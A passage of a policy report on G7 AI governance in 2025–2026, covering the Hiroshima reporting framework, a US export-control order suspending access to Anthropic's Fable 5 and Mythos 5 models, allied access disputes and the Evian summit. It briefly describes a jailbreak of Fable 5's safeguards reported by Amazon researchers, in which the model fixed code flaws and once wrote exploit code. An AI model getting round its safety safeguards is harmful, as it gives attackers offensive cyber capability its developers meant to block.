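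Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described programmes for testing their models but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked. The reports are also hard to compare, because thirteen organisations wrote about their practices as a whole, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models.

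According to the study, some developers of the most general models gave less detail than smaller organisations and directed readers to documents they had published themselves. They did so even though these developers face the closest public attention and have the staff to write detailed answers. Anthropic's report fits this description well. Some answers were less detailed partly because many questions on the form begin "Does your organization", so a company can answer them by saying that it has a policy.

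The OECD took a more favourable view. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD (2025) said in announcing the findings that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Both assessments can be right, because a report may show that testing methods are becoming more sophisticated without showing how well they work. But the OECD's analysis relies on the companies' own accounts, which it had not checked.

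According to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, several participants said that preparing their reports had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These benefits do not depend on outside checks, and they are plausible, particularly for organisations with little previous experience of managing AI risk. Anthropic and OpenAI probably gained less because they already had safety frameworks.

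It is also hard to know how much the code influenced the practices that companies describe. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that companies emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that assesses risks because the EU will require it can report the same work to the G7. Most of the leading American developers reported on their conduct as requested, but their reports do not establish how far they followed the eleven actions, or whether they would have behaved differently without the code.

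Version 2.0 deals with some of the complaints. It combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, which should make the reports easier to compare. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that use them. The OECD says it also takes account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did so and what they found. The OECD still does not verify the answers itself.

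Companies may resist a stricter scheme. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but met objections. Bogen and colleagues note that a company may be reluctant to support closer comparison if it would expose gaps in its practices. Because participation is voluntary, the G7 has to weigh the value of tougher questions against the risk that fewer companies will answer.

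### Kananaskis and the May 2026 declaration

At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the leaders paid more attention to the use of AI than to the conduct of its developers. Their statement, *AI for Prosperity*, promised a roadmap to help businesses adopt the technology. They also set out a common vision for quantum computing and related technologies. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 70 digital commitments at that summit, the most so far, and classes just over two-thirds of them as being about AI.

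One result was a Canadian government toolkit that applies the Hiroshima code to small and medium-sized businesses using AI. It identifies three of the eleven actions as especially hard for them: assessing risks in advance, watching for incidents afterwards and dealing with technical standards. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it recommends resources such as lists of already vetted suppliers and the Hiroshima questionnaire. The quality of developers' answers to the questionnaire therefore matters more. Bogen and colleagues found that firms further down the supply chain often know little about how a model's developers handled data and risk. These firms cannot find out from a report that only says a policy exists.

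The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 launched. They agreed on a declaration covering AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's safety online (G7, 2026). By October the same group could produce only a chair's statement on the security of frontier models.

The ministers mostly endorsed work already under way on the Hiroshima Process. 春夏冬 reports that they praised the revised questionnaire and welcomed plans to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group, a voluntary association of governments that support the process. The group had 69 countries and the European Union as members by August 2026. The ministers also backed seven common principles on protecting children online, which include age checks, parental controls and designing services to be safe from the start. The passages on the Hiroshima Process that 春夏冬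 describes contained no new task for frontier developers, although Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed governments by finding weaknesses in computer systems.

### Grades for governments

The G7 Research Group scores how well governments keep the commitments they make at summits, and by those scores the G7 has a better record on AI. Kirton uses them to argue that the G7 is "a proven performer" in governing AI and quantum technology. The scores do not measure whether companies follow the Hiroshima code.

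For each commitment it assesses, the research group gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work still in progress, or −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The group averages these marks and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. An average of +0.52 becomes 76%, the figure Kirton gives for the United States on AI and quantum technology. The overall figure of 74% corresponds to an average of +0.48, and the 91% for the Kananaskis digital commitments corresponds to +0.82.

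The conversion makes middling results look better than they are. A government that kept every promise only partly would average 0 and receive 50%. An overall score of 74% could mean that members fully kept 74% of the promises and broke the other 26%, or that they fully kept only 48% and partly kept the rest. Scores near the top of the scale are less ambiguous, because a score of 91% requires full compliance in at least 82% of cases.

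Governments also earn marks more for action than for results. A government can comply with a promise to support research by funding a programme, whether or not the research succeeds. The group assesses only a selection of each summit's commitments, so its choice can affect the average. Scott counts 332 digital commitments, 271 of them made since 2016.

The scores are more useful for comparing members or summits, if the group applies the same method each year. The United States, for instance, scored seven points below the average on the Kananaskis commitments but slightly above it on AI and quantum technology overall.

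## How did access to American AI models become a dispute between allies?

European banks and officials were already asking for access to one of Anthropic's models when the US government barred foreigners from using it on 12 June 2026. The order treated British and Canadian users the same way as Russian and Chinese ones, and no ally is known to have obtained an exemption. The United States lifted the order after 18 days, but by December its allies still had no assured access to the most capable American models.

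### Why governments wanted Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It identified more than 10,000 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. According to The Next Web, some were in software that runs European banks, government networks and critical infrastructure. The Next Web also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

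Governments feared the model but also wanted access to it, because it could help organisations find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, which began with about 40 participants, according to CPO Magazine. On 2 June the company announced 150 more in some 15 countries, including ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by then, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

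European banks had more trouble getting access. In April an Anthropic executive said that British banks would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But in May, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the US government had intervened on national security grounds after weeks of talks between Anthropic and European banks, and that the testing group included no European institution. A month later no European bank had the model, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). If Reuters counted British banks as European, the April plan had failed. The US government was therefore probably limiting allies' access informally before it issued any order.

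The EU could not compel American developers to provide access, because its AI Act regulates how companies deploy models in Europe but does not let regulators demand a model. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA had not yet used the model when the June order came.

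### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, both built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that blocked most requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting both models.

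The restriction came in a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic alone, known to lawyers as an "is informed" letter, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Such a letter tells a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* instead says that President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreigners. The directive was separate from the executive order on AI that Trump had signed ten days earlier, which asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release.

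The licence requirement covered every "foreign person", which in US export law means anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. It applied inside the country as well as abroad, so Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States could not use the models they had helped to build.

Lutnick cited a rule meant to keep sensitive items from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners.

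It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the department to reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The essay rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its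 powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later.

Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough either, because many companies connect their own software to Anthropic's models, and a foreign employee could use Fable 5 through that software without an Anthropic account.

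City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a report that the US government originally wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, and did not aim to single out Britain or Europe. Export controls restrict foreigners, so an administration that used them to get a product withdrawn quickly had to write the order against foreigners. If the report is right, excluding allies was a side effect of the legal tool available.

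### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

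The officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security problem. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, said the issue was serious but easy to resolve, and that resolving it was up to Anthropic.

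In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic added that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

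On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. This claim rests on the company's tests of its own product. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to drop the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were only a small advance on rival systems. Their letter is better evidence of how the shutdown harmed defenders than of whether the jailbreak was harmless.

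Anthropic's defence does not fully answer the government's worry. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 as the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials could reasonably fear that if one jailbreak got past those safeguards, a later one would expose much more. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected that someone eventually would. The two sides disagreed about whether a minor failure justifies a recall or the government should wait for a serious one.

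### Britain's request and the return of access

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House over the weekend after the order. The Telegraph quoted one anonymous source close to Trump who said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. US officials also indicated that they would sooner lift the restrictions for everyone than make exceptions for allies. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, complained that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain". Americans had lost access too, but Britain depended on a foreign government to restore it.

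Anthropic's negotiators, led by its co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials in Washington. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reports. More than 100 companies and institutions were expected to regain access, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026), but the administration did not publish its criteria for choosing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The French cybersecurity agency therefore could not use Mythos 5, even though French employees of the approved companies could.

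A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, with no earlier access for Britain.

It isn't clear exactly what the government had demanded. Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic made no comparable promise to allied governments in that announcement.

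At the administration's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration had approved. A foreign customer therefore could not have avoided the problem by switching to the other American company.

Allies regained access to Mythos much later than to Fable. Anthropic no longer needed a licence after 30 June, but said it was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September and, like the British institute, did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected that American companies were going along with a more protectionist administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, predicted that this would continue, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

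OpenAI gave ENISA both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, which is evidence against a general policy of excluding allies. Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1, so the allies cannot easily tell whether to try to persuade the company or the US government.

### The trusted partners scheme

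No single country looked likely to get an exemption, so the allies tried a collective approach. At the opening dinner of the Evian summit on 15 June, several delegations talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use restricted American models. The Financial Times first reported the idea, and three diplomatic sources confirmed it to Reuters. It came from allied delegates who wanted a way around the ban, though none of the accounts attributes it to any one country.

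The delegates had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. If the United States approved a whole country, its banks, hospitals and government agencies might all qualify, but Anthropic would need a way to tell who belonged to that country. A list of companies would be easier to enforce, but it would let Washington choose among an ally's firms without giving the ally's government any say. It could also leave a regulator without access to a model that the banks it supervised were using.

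Nobody published terms setting out what access the partners would receive or who could withdraw it. The letter of 26 June gives some idea of what they might have been, since it created a similar trusted partners scheme for American organisations. Lutnick decided who was on the list, and he could presumably have removed a name by sending another letter. Anthropic decided separately whether to supply the model. If the allies had joined on those terms, either the US government or the company could have ended their access.

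The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* went further, calling the scheme a compromise that emerged from the summit and would divide Western countries into ranks by how much Washington trusted them. In July, Bitter still listed a US-led "trusted partner" programme among the initiatives reported after the summit.

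No government appears to have set up such a scheme for allies by December 2026. Its immediate purpose had been to exempt them from the ban, which was no longer necessary once the controls were lifted on 30 June. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that soon after the US elections in November, Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was still urging the administration to give priority access to members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which suggests that they did not already have it.

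In mid-November, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the declaration is about protecting sensitive technology, energy and transport, and reducing excessive dependence on particular suppliers. The partners agreed to working groups on subjects including AI adoption, but the reported terms do not entitle anyone to use an American model.

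### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, helps explain why an 18-day order worried the allies so much. It argues that international networks for money and information distribute power unevenly, because most of the traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the laws and agencies to use that authority, can exploit other countries' dependence on it. It can cut them off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate.

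One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT data to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, after strong American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law. SWIFT is useful mainly because almost every other bank uses it, so the Iranian banks could not easily move to another system.

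Frontier models fit the chokepoint part of the theory in two respects, jurisdiction and speed. Anthropic is an American company, and it began shutting the models off the day it received the letter. Controls on chips work more slowly, because a country can keep using the chips it has already bought while it looks for another supplier. Customers who use a model on someone else's computers lose it when the service stops.

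Models are a weaker chokepoint in that they are easier to replace. A hospital that loses Fable 5 can switch to another model without persuading every other hospital to switch too, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report. This result does not show that Kimi K2.7 equals Mythos 5 on harder tasks. But a leading model's advantage may last only months, while a country would need years to build factories for advanced chips. The chokepoint is therefore strongest for the few organisations that need the best model for finding flaws, including the agencies that defend power grids and banks.

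The order also hurt American companies, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users of Fable 5 from American ones. SWIFT, by contrast, can disconnect particular banks. The United States could be more selective with Mythos 5, which went to a short list of known organisations. US legal authority over access to models was also much less settled than its authority over chips.

Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect has received less attention in this dispute. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it promised to share reports on threats with the US government. Both are reasonable security measures, and there is no evidence that the government used them to spy on allies. Still, a foreign ministry or bank that sends its code to a model in the United States has to trust the company and the government not to misuse its data or cut off its service.

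The June 2026 order proved to US allies that the US government could cut off their access to American AI models and was willing to accept that result. Still, it would be too strong to say that the United States weaponized its AI companies against its allies. In the theory, weaponizing a hub means exploiting it to gain an advantage over others, and the reported target here was Anthropic.

### What other countries could replace

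Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew that lesson two days after the order. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He said countries should build their own capacity and diversify, and compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble at a few institutions spread to everyone connected to them.

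A company that can switch between Anthropic and OpenAI is safer if one of them has a technical failure or raises its prices. Switching does not protect it from the US government, which restricted both companies' new models in the same month. To guard against such restrictions, a country needs what governments call sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power and suppliers that it can use without another government's permission.

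Earlier in June, before the order, Carney's government had announced a plan to help "middle powers" and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Canada could start with Cohere, which makes language models for businesses and bought the German company Aleph Alpha in 2026. Chan reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press he wanted to extend the company's partnerships to all G7 countries. Customers would own their models and data and run them on local computers. Such a service could replace an American one fairly soon for summarising documents or answering staff questions. A replacement for Mythos 5 is much further off, because Cohere would have to match the leading developers in the ability that Anthropic worked hardest to lead in and to control.

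The European Commission also published a technology sovereignty package that month, which included plans to support European AI. The EU is already building "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers time on its supercomputers, and plans larger "gigafactories" that could train advanced models. Al Majalla notes that these centres would still need cheap energy, a lot of money, and chips from American companies such as Nvidia or from vulnerable Asian supply chains.

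Catching up will be difficult because of the sums involved. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is far too small to pay for a competitor at the frontier, and private investors are planning another £1 billion for infrastructure. Bankers thought that Anthropic alone could raise between $30 billion and $60 billion by selling shares to the public, according to DW. Bitter writes that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards technological independence, but his examples include PROQCIMA, a French programme for quantum computers, which will not replace a language model. Public money can pay for useful specialised systems, or for testing and adapting models that others have made.

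Some countries may instead try to attract American companies. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second place to train its models, and David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, says that hosting training centres is very much in the country's interest. The centres would bring jobs and perhaps some influence, but they would not make access secure. The June order covered transfers to foreigners wherever they took place, so an Australian using an Anthropic model in Sydney would have needed the same licence even if the model ran on computers in that city.

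The quickest protection against losing access is to keep a good model that runs without its developer's help. A government could store the weights of an openly available model on its own computers and test in advance whether its hospitals and agencies could work with it. The model would be less capable, and if it were Chinese, the government would have to check for different security problems. But neither the developer nor a foreign government could switch it off, and the chips running it would keep working even if the United States stopped selling new ones.

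## What happened when AI executives met the G7 leaders at Evian?

The G7 leaders spent about two hours over lunch on 17 June 2026 with executives from twelve technology companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for international cooperation on frontier models. Most people in the room seem to have liked the idea, but the leaders did not adopt a text on it. In other texts, they gave finance officials and cybersecurity experts some work on frontier AI and asked the makers of chatbots to protect children. Macron alone announced a plan for common standards.

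### The guest list

The French presidency made AI the last subject of the summit. Its *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) scheduled a two-hour working lunch at 12.30 on "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence".

The US order against Anthropic did not prompt France to call the meeting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported the French presidential office's guest list before 4 a.m. Washington time on 12 June, and the order almost certainly came later that day. The planned topics were AI infrastructure, networks and regulation, according to Quartz (2026). Altman came at Macron's personal invitation, according to *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

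These companies took part:

| Company | Country | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | Demis Hassabis |
| Meta | United States | Alexandr Wang |
| Salesforce | United States | Marc Benioff |
| Mistral AI | France | Arthur Mensch |
| Cohere | Canada | Aidan Gomez |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Robin Rombach |
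| Domyn | Italy | Uljan Sharka |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Ren Ito |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Victor Riparbelli |
| Sarvam AI | India | Pratyush Kumar or Vivek Raghavan |

Before the summit, French officials gave Reuters eleven of these names, leaving out Domyn, and said the list was incomplete (*Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety*, 2026). They named Kumar for Sarvam, but The National (2026) named Raghavan, the company's founder. The National counted twelve invited executives, while Politico counted eleven chief executives at the table (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). The difference may be Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer, not its chief executive.

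Every G7 country therefore had at least one company at the meeting. The Next Web, in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, says this was because France wanted to present the discussion as global rather than American. Bitter sees it as a sign that the other members want technological sovereignty and regard dependence on the United States as a liability. Neither cites a French official, and France could have had both aims. Including companies from every member country gave the smaller ones a chance to make their own case to the leaders. According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, Gomez told them that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, meaning that China should not hold second place.

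Macron said the leaders of all the partner countries joined the discussion, which would mean Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. A press photograph published by Brookings shows the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, at the lunch. India was the only one of the five with a company represented, although South Korea's Naver and Samsung had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. The G7 Information Centre's *Participants* (2026) also lists the leaders of Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, but Macron mentioned them only in connection with the talks on the Middle East and Ukraine.

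### Seats and separate meetings

At the lunch, Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, with Amodei opposite him. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick joined him. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic five days earlier.

Axios reports that Altman also met separately with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit.

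The photographs are better evidence of what Macron wanted than of what the companies could do. Exame notes that he has long courted technology executives to make France a centre for AI, and he could receive them like heads of government without giving anything up. None of the accounts mentions an agreement from the separate meetings.

### What the heads of the three labs proposed

France closed the lunch to the press, and the three companies differed in how much they disclosed. OpenAI released excerpts of Altman's speech, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters, so Altman's position is known largely through what his company chose to publish. Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks became public mainly in fragments from anonymous sources. When CNBC asked for comment, Anthropic declined and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond. Axios wrote that it had confirmed key remarks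 by all three men but did not say how.

Altman asked for an international forum where countries would agree on standards for testing models, receive impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he said, as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He added that no single lab should make the decisions. According to Axios, he also told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law, though it appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies. This implied that OpenAI would comply with an order like the one Anthropic had received, which can't have reassured anyone who feared losing access.

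Amodei proposed a US-led coalition of democracies that would cooperate on structured access to frontier models (presumably access for approved users on agreed conditions) and on trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. Its members would also work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. CNBC reported these details from an anonymous source, and The Next Web repeated them. Axios confirmed a separate remark, in which Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

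Hassabis called for a technical standards body led by the United States, with the support of the leading labs and in close cooperation with other democracies. According to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report based on people familiar with the talks, the body could revise its standards every quarter as new risks appeared, and Hassabis said he had been working on the idea. He also said the subject was too important to leave to technologists.

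All three told the leaders to hurry. Hassabis spoke of three to five years, and Axios quotes him saying humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", the point at which some expect AI to advance beyond human control or understanding. Amodei thought models would be better than humans at everything within one or two years, and Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in about the same time. The executives mostly warned about cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear weapons and war, and hardly mentioned jobs or inequality.

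In their quoted remarks, Altman and Amodei disagreed less sharply than Manthorpe suggests in writing that Altman rejected Amodei's call to control access and isolate China. Altman said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty" and let everyone on Earth benefit from the technology, while Amodei put more weight on keeping it from adversaries. According to Axios, all three executives wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the process OpenAI had in mind, so the two also differed less over American leadership than their speeches suggest.

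Hassabis and Altman disagreed more clearly about the role of the labs. Hassabis wanted the leading labs to support the standards body, while Altman warned that the real dangers of AI could become a justification for "concentrating power in the hands of the few". He acknowledged that this warning applied to OpenAI too. But any forum that tests frontier models will need the companies' cooperation unless governments make testing compulsory, so Altman's version would not necessarily leave the labs with less influence.

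The companies had commercial reasons to want common standards. Kirton pointed out the day before the lunch that they would rather not comply with eight sets of national rules, or fifty more from the American states. Amodei had another reason to speak well of American leadership, because his company was negotiating with the Commerce Department to get its models back. He may also have believed what he said, and the leaked fragments are not enough to show how much each motive mattered.

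Mensch was the most openly sceptical of the executives. He told Politico after the lunch that American companies tend to ask others to trust the standards they set at home and then export. He argued that owning and enforcing the standards was a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mistral competes with those companies, so he had an interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable. A standard that only the largest developers can afford to meet would protect them from smaller rivals. Riparbelli disagreed about the priority and told Politico that standards were the most realistic thing for the group to agree on.

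### What the leaders said

Nobody at the lunch confronted Trump about the order. People familiar with the talks told Manthorpe that no one mentioned it directly, and Mensch said on the record that the group had touched on it only by discussing the interdependence of supply chains. Politico obtained accounts from five people who were there, and one participant's notes recorded several mentions of China. The leaders and executives found it easier to agree about China, a rival that was not at the lunch. Politico suggested that the friendly mood might revive international work on AI safety. The others at the lunch may also have been friendly because they thought a public argument with Trump would not help while his officials were still deciding what to do about Anthropic.

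Macron spoke more bluntly to the press. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", the Associated Press reports. When a reporter asked whether he and others had sought access to Anthropic's models, he said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He could have done this without mentioning the order, or in another conversation with the Americans. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if customers thought someone might switch off their services. He said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

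Two anonymous people told CNBC that Carney had agreed the United States could lead a coalition. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC. That anonymous account is the evidence for The Next Web's headline that Canada said "yes" to a US-led coalition. Before the summit, Carney had said in a speech in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to Chan. These positions are compatible, because a country with several AI suppliers, including its own, has less to lose by letting Washington lead on standards.

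Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, avoided criticising the United States. In public comments on the meeting, she said Europe and America should work together on AI because they had common security interests. She also argued for access on economic grounds, saying it was in both sides' interest that people and companies "can safely use the best AI models", as quoted in ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The EU's negotiating position differed from the other members' because its AI Act already requires developers to test their most capable models and inform regulators.

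Keir Starmer agreed that standards were urgent but did not choose between the executives' proposals, according to Manthorpe's sources. He told the meeting that governments had to protect children and free speech while advancing AI, or they would "lose the consent of the public". Giorgia Meloni of Italy credited the mood of the summit to the new agreement between the United States and Iran, Financial Express reports in *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

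Two people at the meeting told Politico that Trump's remarks turned to his uncle, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to the ceasefire with Iran. At his press conference, Trump called the meeting excellent and said that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States was leading China. He said talks with Anthropic were "going fine". In these reported comments, he did not commit the United States to common standards or to giving its allies access. Axios wrote that Trump and his officials had discussed a US-led effort on standards, but the person it quoted on the subject was Lehane, an OpenAI executive.

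### The paragraph on frontier models

The G7 leaders' written agreement on frontier models is three sentences in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on finance, productivity and labour markets. They ask the G7 cyber expert group, "as appropriate", to share more information and identify best practices in light of recent frontier models. They also encourage cybersecurity agencies and other institutions to talk more within existing G7 groups.

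The paragraph sets no deadline, creates no new body, and doesn't mention testing models before release or giving allies access to them. Reuters reported that day that the leaders had told officials to assess the effects of frontier models, which sounds a little firmer than the paragraph's own word, "discuss". The instructions to the cyber experts were more practical, because those experts were already meeting and could begin sharing information without another decision by the leaders.

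No companies are named in the paragraph, but the finance officials are to hold their discussions in coordination with supervisors and representatives of "global financial institutions and tech companies". That gives AI developers a recognised place in the follow-up, which internet companies did not get from the Deauville declaration. They share that place with the banks, and the ministers remain in charge of the discussion.

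Two other passages could be mistaken for a response to the US order. The leaders promise to identify weaknesses in critical technologies and reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, but they do so in a paragraph on "non-market policies and practices", a phrase the G7 generally uses about China. They also call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, in a discussion of energy and other commodities.

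Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement. Brazil and India did not, although their leaders had been invited to the same lunch.

### The call to protect minors

Much of the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which covers people under 18, concerns social media and other online services, but one passage deals with chatbots. The leaders recognise that conversational AI can harm young people's well-being and safety. They say providers need to apply safety settings by default, including parental controls and ways to establish a user's age, "in a timely manner", according to the text quoted in Asianet Newsable's *G7, India Demand Overhaul of Digital World for Children's Safety*.

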